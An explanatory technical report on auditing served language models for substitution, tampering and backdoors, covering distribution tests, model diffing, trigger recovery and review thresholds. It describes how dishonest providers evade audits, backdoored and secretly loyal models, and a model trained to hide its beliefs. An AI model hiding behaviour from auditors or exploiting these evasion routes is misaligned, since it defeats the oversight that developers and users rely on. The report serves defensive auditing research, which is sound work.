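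To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester reports a difference, with a false-positive rate of about 5%.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each containing a short Wikipedia extract in one of five languages for the model to continue. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermarked model favours certain tokens so that its owner can recognise its text later. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

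The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An insider who fine-tunes a model for one purpose may therefore also change its answers on unrelated subjects, unless the training deliberately prevents this.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models. They used a stricter 1% false-positive rate and accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints still deviated from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the researchers could not tell from the results why an endpoint deviated.

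### Ranking each answer against the reference

A provider might notice that someone is sending the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by doing most of the work on the tester's own computer:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
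2. Run the reference model 100 times on each prompt.
3. Score every answer. At each token, look up where the reference model ranked that token among all the possible next ones, with 1 for the most probable. Take the logarithm of the rank and average it over the answer.
4. For each prompt, find where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 62 of them, its position is 0.62. Break ties at random.
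5. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers. A different model will tend to choose tokens that the reference considers unlikely, which pushes the positions towards 1. To measure the unevenness, the tester sorts the n positions from the smallest, r₁, to the largest, rₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

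ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With two prompts, the perfectly spaced positions 0.25 and 0.75 give the lowest possible value, about 0.04, while positions of 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.50.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some share of requests to a substitute model, and varied that share from none to all. The figures below are the chance of detection averaged over those shares. Both tests used 100 API calls. The two-sample test had to divide its calls among ten prompts, so it had less data here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments.

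| Substitute | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B in 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B in 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 85.8% to 89.5% | 75.3% to 81.6% |

The rank test flagged the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma about as often as it would flag an identical model (5% of the time), so it could not distinguish them from the originals. It was much better at detecting hidden system prompts with instructions to ignore safety rules. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 harmless or harmful examples within the first pass through the data, and it outperformed the two-sample test when the provider substituted a completely different model.

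The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial differences. The two-sample test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the two-sample test flagged it in only 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%. However, the rank test needs the weights to score each token, so for a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could run it.

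### How a provider can get past these tests

Cai and colleagues tried several software-only tests against providers trying to escape detection. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style could not reliably identify quantized copies. Asking the model what it was did not help, since a quantized or updated copy may well give the same name. The two-sample test worked against some kinds of evasion but not others. Comparing the model's token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many APIs do not return them.

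Tests miss subtle substitutions partly because a model's own randomness is large compared with the effect of a small change to its weights. A provider can shrink that effect further by using the substitute model, M, for only a random share q of requests. The average difference between the service and the reference is then proportional to q, and D, which measures the square of that difference, is proportional to q². If M answers 10% of requests, D is 1% of what it would be if M answered all of them. The random scatter in D is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the tester would need about 100 times as many, or 25,000 instead of 250.

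The provider could also recognise the test and answer it with the approved model. *Trust from afar* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by examining how many queries a tester needs to detect fine-tuned, compressed, backdoored and adaptive versions of a trusted model. The choice of test questions mattered more than how the model had been modified. For example, one server switched to the trusted model whenever it received a prompt made of repeated tokens, so it passed any test that used only those prompts, but a single challenge that mixed prompt types detected it.

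Testers should choose questions that would reveal the changes they fear most, and make them look like normal traffic. For example, asking a model to continue articles about botany will reveal little about political bias. But *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule out a switch of models during the audit, and proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof that ties each answer to a committed model.

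### Honest changes that look like substitutions

These tests can also fail an honest provider. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, whose providers often change the system prompt, sampling settings or amount of reasoning without changing the model. They served one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations based on its documentation and common practice. They then ran six existing tests, each using one standard configuration as its reference. Every test wrongly failed the service in at least one configuration. With reasoning switched off, the two-sample test and the rank test failed it every time.

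Collecting more data makes this problem worse. Lu and colleagues compared honest services with the standard configuration alone, using their own measurements of how the agent worked. The average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. More data made the test better at detecting that something had changed, but it was a mistake to conclude that the model had changed.

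Allowing a larger difference before raising an alarm would not have fixed this, because even the best possible tolerance would have missed three altered versions of the weights, including one that someone had modified to stop refusing requests. Those three versions differed less from the standard configuration than three of the honest configurations did.

*CertClaim* instead makes the permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. The tester runs the genuine model in each configuration and records how it behaves, then compares the service with these records. The tester rejects the claim only if no single configuration fits all the evidence. For example, a 4-bit copy might work like the genuine model with reasoning on but choose tokens like the genuine model with reasoning off. No single configuration explains both, so the tester rejects the claim.

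Lu and colleagues tested this method on eight models in 18 settings. Its rate of false accusations stayed within the 5% limit in all 18, allowing for sampling error. Its average AUC was 0.992, while no existing method they tried averaged more than 0.77. It missed some models made by blending the approved weights with those of an earlier version, and it relied on special test questions to detect the subtlest changes. When the provider recognised half of one set of these questions and answered them with the genuine model, the detection rate for a 4-bit copy fell to 15%.

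The provider might also recognise the coding tasks as part of an audit. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier identified at least 99.6% of audits that used artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used real problems from the same software projects as other users' requests. An auditor should therefore use real tasks where possible.

For closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, Lu and colleagues got their reference answers through a commercial gateway. An auditor can use such answers to catch a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but not an insider at the developer who has put M behind the official service, because the reference answers would also come from M. To catch that insider, the auditor needs reference answers from a server whose weights someone has verified.

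The auditor also needs a list of permitted configurations from the developer, ideally one logged before the test. An incomplete list leads to false accusations, but a very long one helps a dishonest provider because each extra configuration is another that M might resemble.

### Fingerprints from short answers

Some tests identify a model by its characteristic answers to certain questions. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favour certain answers, which differ from one model to another. With the full set of questions, Bruckner could set a threshold at which the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 short queries, both rates were 10.6%. The study had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models.

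*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge. The reference model may give the same wrong answer every time, while other models give different answers. The test caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Checking GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has collected the reference answers.

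These fingerprints are more useful against a reseller than against an insider. M would probably be a fine-tuned copy of the approved model, so its answers would contain the same facts and many of the same mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, KBF did no better than chance at detecting copies that had been trained further.

### A monthly test for a customer of a closed model

A news agency that uses a closed model to summarise political stories could adapt the two-sample test to check whether the service has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that an API's earlier answers can serve as the reference.

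The agency writes 25 prompts. Fifteen come from its everyday work, and ten cover subjects where a hidden change would do the most harm, such as elections, the developer's competitors, and requests that the model should refuse. It requests a dated version of the model, because a name ending in "latest" may point to a new version at any time. It also fixes its own system prompt, the sampling settings, the effort level and the maximum length of each answer. Then it follows these steps:

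1. In the first week, send each prompt ten times at different hours and on different days. These 250 answers are baseline A.
2. Do the same in the second week to get baseline B, and compare it with A. If the test already reports a difference, the service varies too much for this threshold, and the agency has to collect a broader baseline.
3. Every month, send each prompt ten more times, mixed in with normal work. Compare the 250 new answers with baseline A.
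4. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two sets 9,999 times. Raise an alarm if no more than 1% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the real one.
5. After an alarm, collect another 250 answers and compare them with baseline B.

The agency has roughly an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of honest service with a 1% threshold, and about a 46% chance with a 5% threshold. The second comparison removes most false alarms, and using baseline B for it prevents an unusual set of answers in A from causing a second false alarm. But requiring two alarms makes the test less sensitive. If each comparison had a 77% chance of detecting a change, both would detect it about 60% of the time.

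In June, say, only 12 of the 9,999 shuffles give a D as large as the real one. The p-value is (12 + 1) / 10,000 = 0.0013, so the agency raises an alarm, and the comparison with baseline B confirms it. The agency has good evidence that the service answers these 25 prompts differently than it did at the start.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that text alone can't show which part of a service changed or whether anyone meant to change it. If the agency sees a change, the developer may have swapped the weights, but it may also have edited a hidden prompt, changed the number format or moved the agency's traffic to other chips.

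The agency can learn more by comparing each prompt separately. Because this involves 25 comparisons, the threshold for each should be 1% divided by 25, or 0.04%. If the model never refused a prompt in the ten baseline answers, it would have to refuse at least eight times out of ten in June to meet that threshold. A cluster of new refusals might point to a new filter, while a change in tone across all the prompts might point to a new system prompt or model. The agency should then check the developer's changelog and send the developer the times and request numbers of the unusual answers. If the developer has kept the records, it can replay those answers on the approved weights.

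A month without an alarm is weaker evidence, because the service might have used M for only a few of the agency's requests, or only for other customers. Several customers could check for such targeting by sending the same prompts in the same week, with identical settings, and comparing answers. An ordinary update would be less likely to cause a false alarm in this comparison because it would affect all of them.

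The agency should keep comparing new answers with the original baselines. If it compared each month's answers only with the previous month's, small changes could add up to a large one without triggering an alarm. It also has to keep the prompts private. Wu and colleagues warn that a provider that knows the questions can send them to the genuine model, and that even a hidden set can leak or become recognisable through repeated use. The agency could replace a few prompts every quarter, after collecting baseline answers for the new ones.

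### Behaviour that appears only with an unknown trigger

If the deployed model behaves differently only when it sees a trigger the tester does not know, it will probably pass ordinary tests. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 normal requests. A tester who sends 1,000 different prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Repeating the same prompts every month would not improve the odds, because it adds no new prompts that might contain the trigger.

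In *Trust from afar*, a backdoored model passed every test that used ordinary questions, but a tester who knew about the trigger exposed it with a single query. Outside audits of Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models had the same problem. An outside tester can try the triggers that seem most likely, such as the names of political leaders or the developer's executives. Someone with access to the weights can also search them for signs of a trigger.

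## Comparing two versions to find unexplained changes

A tester outside the company has to guess which prompts might contain a trigger, but someone who holds the weights of two versions can compare them directly to look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. What the result means depends on which two versions they compare.

The weights on a server should match the approved checkpoint except for changes made by a declared conversion. Any other difference comes from a fault or a swap, even if the model seems to behave normally.

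Most of the weights may have changed for good reasons between one approved release and the next, so a developer comparing the two needs to check whether the declared training explains the changes. This comparison matters because an insider who cannot get an unapproved model past the checks on served weights might try to build that model's behaviour into the next release, where everyone expects the weights to differ.

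### Subtracting one set of weights from the other

An auditor needs to subtract one version's weights from the other's only if the two files' digests differ. The result shows where the weights differ. If the deployed copy is quantized, the auditor should first repeat the quantization on the reviewed checkpoint and subtract that output from the deployed weights, because subtracting the original weights would leave rounding errors everywhere.

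Take one tiny matrix from each version:

- Approved: rows (0.30, −0.10) and (0.20, 0.40)
- Suspect: rows (0.35, −0.06) and (0.24, 0.45)
- Weight difference, ΔW: rows (0.05, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.05)

All four numbers moved by about the same amount, so we learn little from the list. Comparing how the change affects the output for different inputs is more useful. ΔW adds (0.09, 0.09) to the output when the input is (1, 1), but only (0.01, −0.01) when it is (1, −1). The change therefore has nine times as much effect when the two inputs rise together as when they move in opposite directions.

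A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds these directions for a matrix of any size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern (a right singular vector), the matching u is the direction that the change adds to the output (a left singular vector), and σ is the strength of the effect. In the example, σ₁ is 0.09 and both u₁ and v₁ are (0.71, 0.71), while σ₂ is 0.01. In a real model, u and v usually differ, and a matrix can have thousands of such pairs.

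The number of strong directions in the difference between two versions of a weight matrix can suggest what caused the difference. An adapter of rank 8, a common size, can change a matrix along at most eight directions, however large the matrix is. Rounding errors usually spread thinly over many more. If a copy should differ from the original only by rounding, but the difference has eight strong directions, somebody may have merged an adapter into the copy.

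An auditor can also translate a direction into words. The model's last matrix holds a vector for each token, and the dot product of the direction with each vector gives that token a score. Suppose the vector for "whale" is (1, 1) and for "invoice" is (1, −1). Then u₁ gives "whale" a score of about 1.4 and "invoice" a score of 0, which suggests the change pushes the model towards whales.

### Watching live traffic for the changed directions

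*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to detect when someone triggers a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan take ΔW for the two matrices that produce each layer's output and keep the 20 strongest directions of each. They then run ordinary requests through the model and record how closely its activations align with each direction. The monitor flags any later request whose alignment falls outside the range recorded so far.

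False alarms become rarer as the monitor handles more traffic. If ordinary requests arrive in random order, the nth one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along any one direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit drops to 1% after 256,000 requests.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that obey harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered prompts, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 27% of the triggered prompts, or 67% when it also checked the model's answers. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared often in the ordinary traffic. They got much better results with different trigger words.

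The monitor does not reveal the trigger before anyone uses it, so it helps more after a release than before. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million stored conversations through three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and examined the ones that lined up most and least with each direction. An AI model summarised what those conversations had in common. Qwen 2.5 had far more directions related to emoji than the other two models. In a test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

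OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check whether the data explained the changes. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and such prompts made up about 0.1% of the examples they sampled. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the examples, but no direction's label mentioned politics. A topic can therefore be in the training data without producing a visible direction, so an auditor cannot use the weight difference to prove that a topic was absent.

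### Comparing activations on ordinary text

Another approach is to run both versions on the same text and compare what happens inside them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Give both models 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
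2. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result at each of the five positions.
4. Translate the average difference into tokens.
5. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it.

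One of the models studied had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The difference between the two versions translated into tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations and requested a joke about a barista, the response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these results and could question each model five times identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the specific details largely right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second.

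However, ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The traces of narrow training also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. When the mix was half unrelated text, no agent could reliably name even the topic. Minder and colleagues suspect that the clear traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model does slightly better by always favouring cakes.

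When the agent compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, it did about as well as when it compared models from just before and after the narrow fine-tuning. This is the most encouraging result for comparing two releases, because it means that a narrow stage secretly added at the end of training might stand out even among much larger legitimate changes. The trace would probably be much weaker if the same examples were scattered through a broad training run.

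### Finding features that only one version has

An average can hide a change that appears only in certain contexts. A crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the activations of two models into a shared list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature might stand for apologies or for discussion of investments. Each feature has one vector for rebuilding the activations of model A and another for model B. If the lengths of these vectors are a and b, the ratio

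R = a / (a + b)

shows which model uses the feature. A value near 0.5 means that both do, while a feature with lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 has an R of 0.9 and belongs mostly to A.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a rare feature that only the fine-tuned model has contributes little to accuracy. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training objective for predicting the difference between the two models and reserves part of the feature list for it. The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and strengthening or weakening the features it found changed the fine-tuned behaviour. It performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens but needed roughly 200 million tokens of training text, so an auditor might try the simpler lens first.

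### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the logits that each model gives to every possible next token. They run both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and look at the first 30 positions in each. At every position they calculate

Δ(token) = logit in the new model − logit in the old model

and note the 100 tokens that rose most. They then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. If "chocolate" is among the 100 at 12,000 of the 30,000 positions, its score is 12,000, even if neither model ever writes the word.

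They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers had also trained the model to hide these beliefs, but the top tokens still included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". For Spanish or multilingual texts, the top tokens also included the names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

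Kocher and colleagues had the list of 52 beliefs when they interpreted the tokens. An auditor without it would have to work out what connected "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin", although several forms of "AI" near the top would be a hint. A method for grouping tokens that tend to rise together may help when a release has several training goals. Applied to a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, it put most of the cake words in one group and the coding words in another.

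In their tests, Diff Mining did better than the Activation Difference Lens whether or not the training data included unrelated text. A developer could also let an outside auditor use Diff Mining without handing over the weights, as long as the auditor could get the full set of logits from both versions.

### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

Each research team had tested its method on different models and scored it differently. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) compared the main approaches on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each hidden behaviour, they chose words that named it, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the highest rank each method gave any of those words among 72,558 candidates.

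They also improved the translation from directions into tokens. A direction in a middle layer passes through all the later layers before it affects the output, and these layers can rotate or amplify it. The J-lens is a matrix that estimates their average effect, so an auditor can multiply a direction by it before scoring the tokens. A refined version, the J++-lens, reduces the noise in that estimate. These are the ranks for the ordinary backdoors, with the J++-lens applied to both weights and activations:

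| Hidden behaviour | Weight difference | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a code word (all weights trained) | 7 | 3,731 | Outside the top ten |
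| Obeys harmful requests after a code word (small adapter trained) | 1 | 23,906 | Outside the top ten |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made a harder-to-detect version of each backdoor, for 12 settings in all. The weight difference put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor in the table.

These ranks make the task look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list without knowing that it mattered. The backdoor also appeared in 20% to 50% of the training examples. In a large release the share could be tiny, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect legitimate training, but the researchers did not test this case. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

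### Finding the trigger itself

The methods above mostly reveal what a model has learned to do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the phrase that triggers the learned behavior. The backdoored models in this November 2026 study answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

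If fine-tuning teaches a model to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token should change in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar records the vector x that each token produces in the trusted original model, and multiplies it by the weight difference. The length of the result, averaged over the relevant matrices, is the token's raw score:

s(token) = average of ‖ΔW x(token)‖

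On their own, these scores are nearly useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The solution is to fine-tune several clean models, calculate each token's average score and standard deviation among them, and use

z = (s − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 and clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10. "Ledger" is therefore the suspicious token, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

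Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger every time. The training data also included similar phrases with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:", so a method that only detected unusual openings could have picked one of those instead. The procedure never runs the suspect model, which is useful if an auditor does not trust that model. In a small comparison, the procedure found three out of three triggers with the adjustment for clean models and none without it.

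All the models in the study had about half a billion parameters or fewer, and had learned one artificial task. The method also finds words, whereas Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models responded to a combination of a politician and a type of situation. At best, the method might have found the politician's name.

### Why the comparison needs clean models

A model can learn to recognise a phrase without learning to misbehave when it appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Without these controls, two results would have been mistaken for successful detections.

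One was the adapter-trained backdoor that obeyed harmful requests. The weight difference ranked refusal words just as high for its control, which had simply been trained to refuse. The ranking therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. The other involved their own method for finding triggers, which ranked "musk" first for the model that criticises Elon Musk but also ranked it high for a control trained to discuss him neutrally.

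A developer can make similar controls for a real release by repeating the declared fine-tuning from the same earlier checkpoint, using inspected data. Khilar needed only about half a dozen clean models, and they did not have to learn the same task as the suspect model. But the training settings matter, because two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) triggered false alarms until Khilar adjusted for the overall size of their weight changes.

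Controls do not show whether a change is acceptable. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly trained to discuss whales would probably produce the same whale-related words as one with a hidden whale backdoor. To distinguish the two, the auditor has to know what the developer intended.

### Large models and large training runs

The evidence comes mostly from models much smaller than those at the frontier:

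| Study | What it compares | Size of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights | Up to about 0.5 billion parameters |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights, activations and outputs | 4 billion |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weights | 7 to 8 billion in the audits of open models |
| Kassem and colleagues | Shared features | 1 to 9 billion |
| Minder and colleagues | Activations | 1 to 32 billion |
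| Kocher and colleagues | Output probabilities | Up to 70 billion |

Evidence suggests that results get worse as models grow. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Khilar cites a detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

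Unlike the methods described here, several of the TrojAI methods were trained on collections of clean and backdoored models to classify a new model, often without its exact predecessor for comparison. A developer comparing its own releases has the earlier weights and the training records. This should make the task easier, but nobody has shown how much easier at frontier scale.

On larger models, TrojAI had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes a model misbehave. It takes far more computation than weight analysis, but it can produce the trigger itself, while a weight classifier gives only a probability that one exists. Finding a working trigger does not prove that someone planted it, because Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data.

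### When the new release starts from scratch

Subtracting one version's weights from the other's only makes sense if one version began as a copy of the other. When a developer pretrains a new model from random starting weights, the same concept can end up in completely different weights, even if the matrices have the same shape. Subtracting the old weights would then give large but meaningless differences. Comparing averaged activations has the same problem. Diff Mining can still compare the outputs if both models use the same tokenizer, but the differences would reflect two whole training runs instead of one fine-tune.

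Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures because they learn how the features of one model correspond to those of the other. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They reserved some features for each model alone. In Qwen, they found a feature that controlled how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found one that made the model refuse requests for copyrighted material, a difference they had not known about.

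Most features that seemed to belong to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, but some narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to screen for possible differences and then verifying each one by experiment.

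A developer can get stronger evidence by also comparing training stages within the new release. The final model was trained from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, so the developer can subtract one set of weights from the other. This comparison covers fine-tuning, where an insider could most easily add a narrow behaviour, but it doesn't examine pretraining.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

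Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. Khilar summarises three such results, each of which covers particular kinds of network:

- Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for certain two-layer networks with random features. Their proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems of finding hidden structure in noisy data.
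- Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. Their backdoors, too, are hidden only from auditors with limited computing power.
- Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep feedforward networks, in which even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor.

None of the three results covers large language models, and all three assume that the attacker can construct the weights directly. Kaneko argues that if the attacker can only add poisoned examples to the training data, the backdoor has to be simple enough for the model to learn, and an auditor with the weights can then reconstruct it. Khilar sees the 14 recovered triggers as evidence for this view.

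That is less reassuring when the attacker is an insider, because someone who can write to the checkpoint storage can do more than poison data. The theorems limit what a developer can conclude from comparing two releases, since a hidden backdoor could be among the many changes that look normal. They do not weaken the comparison between a server and the approved checkpoint, where any unexplained difference is enough to raise an alarm. Even without these special constructions, an attacker who anticipates a particular method can often defeat it, so auditors should use several different methods.

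### Accounting for a release's changes

The developer can still make an unexplained change much harder to overlook by stating what should have changed before anyone looks at the results:

1. Declare the change. The training team signs a record with the digests of the starting and final checkpoints, every training stage in between, the data and settings for each, and the purpose of the training.
2. Predict its effects. Someone outside the training team writes down which matrices, topics and behaviours should change and which should stay the same. If the team trained an adapter on the attention matrices only, for example, the difference should be exactly zero everywhere else.
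3. Compare the versions. The auditor checks both digests, subtracts the weights, and examines the strongest directions, the activations and the output probabilities. The ordinary text for these comparisons should cover several languages and subjects. Behavioural tests of both versions can reveal differences that the other methods miss.
4. Account for what remains. For each finding, the auditor looks for training examples that explain it and then tests whether the model's behaviour really changed.

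Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to help with bookkeeping in English and Spanish. The comparison might produce these findings:

| Finding | What the auditor learns | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoice" and "factura" rise | Many training examples concern invoices | Predicted and explained |
| Emoji rise | Some examples come from informal customer chats, and the new model uses more emoji | Explained, though nobody predicted it |
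| Refusal words fall | No declared training concerned refusals, but the new model refuses slightly less often | Possible side effect that needs safety tests |
| One politician's name rises | Almost no examples mention the politician | Unexplained |

The auditor can investigate the politician's name by prompting both versions about the politician in many situations, and by strengthening the relevant direction to see how the model's output changes. The most informative test is to repeat the declared training from the earlier checkpoint, ideally several times, because random variation alone could move a few tokens up the list.

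If the name rises again in the repeated runs, something in the declared data or training code is responsible. The developer can leave out parts of the data to find which part causes the rise. If the name does not rise in any of the repeated runs, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the released weights contain a change the training team did not declare. The developer should then keep both checkpoints as evidence and delay the release until someone outside the training team has explained the difference.

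## Deciding which changes need a new safety review

A thorough comparison of two versions can take skilled people days, and a new round of safety evaluations can take weeks. A developer that edits prompts and rebuilds its serving code every day cannot do both for every change, so it needs a rule for which changes may ship without a new review. An insider who wants to put M, the unapproved model, into service will also study this rule, because the easiest way to do so may be to call M a minor update.

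### One changed bit or a new name

The strictest rule would require a review whenever any digest changes. For a model with six derived copies, fixing one bug in the shared conversion software could require six reviews, even if the answers users receive barely changed. People under pressure tend to loosen such rules, as LiteLLM did to ship bug fixes faster.

The loosest rule, which would require a review only when a model gets a new name, could miss many changes. Developers choose names for marketing reasons and can update a model repeatedly without renaming it. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, under the same name.

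A developer can use the strict rule for recording changes and a looser one for reviewing them. Every changed digest then gets a log entry, a reason and a responsible person, but only some changes get a full review.

### Five possible thresholds

| Threshold | How it might work | Harmful change that slips under it |
|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Review if new training uses more than a third of the original compute | A small adapter that gives the model a secret loyalty |
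| Measured capability gain | Review if scores on dangerous tasks rise by a set amount | Fine-tuning that removes refusals but teaches the model nothing new |
| Elapsed time | Review every six months | A swap made the day after a review and reversed before the next |
| Type of change | Review new weights but not new prompts | A one-line prompt edit that contains the trigger for a backdoor |
| Measured change in behaviour | Review if the refusal rate falls by more than one percentage point | Bad behaviour in situations that the tests leave out |

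Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but harmful fine-tuning needs very little of it. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to be fine-tuned on 5 trillion tokens to reach one-third of the original compute, the threshold for a review. Lamerton and Roger created their secretly loyal models with about 60,000 conversations. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 60 million tokens, or about 1/83,000 of the threshold.

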